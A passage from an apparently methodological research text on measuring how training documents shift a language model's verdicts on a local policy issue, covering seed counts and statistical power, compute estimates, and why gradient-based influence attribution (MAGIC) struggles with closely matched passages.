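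*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² ÷ (difference)²

Detecting a difference of 5 points requires about 27 seeds per set, and detecting a difference of 10 points requires about 7. With so few seeds, adding one or two would be wise.

With one copy per set, the random difference between two copies would have a standard deviation of about 8.5 points, so a gap of 5 points or more would appear over half the time even if the text had no effect. A researcher who treated every answer as a separate unit would miss this and calculate that about 1,500 answers per set were enough, which a single copy could supply. Collecting 4,000 answers from each copy instead of 400 would only reduce the number of seeds needed from 27 to 23.

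Using the same seeds in every set helps more if copies with the same seed tend to err in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, about 15 seeds would be enough to detect a 5-point difference.

The hypothesis predicts a small effect on verdicts, so the experiment must also be able to show that an effect is small. With 27 unpaired seeds per set, the margin of error is about 3.5 points, so a measured difference of zero would rule out effects much larger than that. A study with five seeds could miss an effect of 8 points.

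Changing only the seed doesn't capture the variation between passages. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's benchmark scores differed by up to 9 points depending on which model had written the documents. Each seed's run should therefore use a different random sample from a large pool of passages by several writers. The researchers should also repeat the experiment on other issues, ones on which the base model is fairly evenly divided, so that its verdicts can shift in either direction.

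This much repetition is practical only with continued pretraining. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours on H100 chips for each model they pretrained from scratch. Running several seeds would have taken too much computation, so their error bars cover only variation between eight versions of the prompt. Training an 8-billion-parameter copy on the proposed text would take roughly a quarter of an hour on one such chip, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. All 162 copies for one issue would take about 40 hours, not counting post-training and testing.

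### Tracing answers to documents

Researchers could also take a finished model and estimate each training document's influence on two possible outputs, "The main issue is public order" (emphasis) and "The town should refuse" (stance). A document's *influence* on an output is how much the output's probability would change if the document had been missing from the training text. If emphasis and stance have separate sources, the documents with the most influence on one output should differ from those with the most influence on the other.

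Retraining a model without each document in turn would take far too much compute, so researchers estimate influence from *gradients*. A gradient describes how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's prediction of a text. A passage gets a high score if learning it moves the parameters in a direction that also makes the output more probable. A method called MAGIC works backwards through the whole training process.

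Brazilek and Dunn tried MAGIC before comparing separately trained copies. As they expanded their data from 100 matched pairs to 1,000, the estimated effects shrank towards zero, and the features that appeared strongest changed sign between versions of the data. They also checked the estimates against the results of leaving out groups of documents, and these checks were inconsistent across seeds.

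They attribute the failure to the matching. Two passages that differ in only one feature have almost identical gradients, so the difference between them is easily lost in noise from the order of training. Suppose two passages have true influences of 1.00 and 0.98, each measured with an error of 0.05. The difference is 0.02, but its error is about 0.07. Averaging over many pairs would help if the errors were independent, but all passages in one training run share the same sequence of updates, so their errors may be correlated.

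MAGIC had worked in an earlier study that compared Wikipedia edits about animal welfare with random Wikipedia text on other subjects, where the gradients differed much more. In the rally experiment, it might therefore distinguish passages about rallies from passages about railways. It would probably fail at the most important comparison, between a passage that ends by setting out the council's options and one that ends by endorsing refusal. Closely matched passages are better at isolating one feature, but the difference in their influence is harder to measure. Attribution is more useful for searching a real corpus for documents that seem to affect a verdict. Researchers could then remove those documents and retrain the model to see whether the verdict changes.
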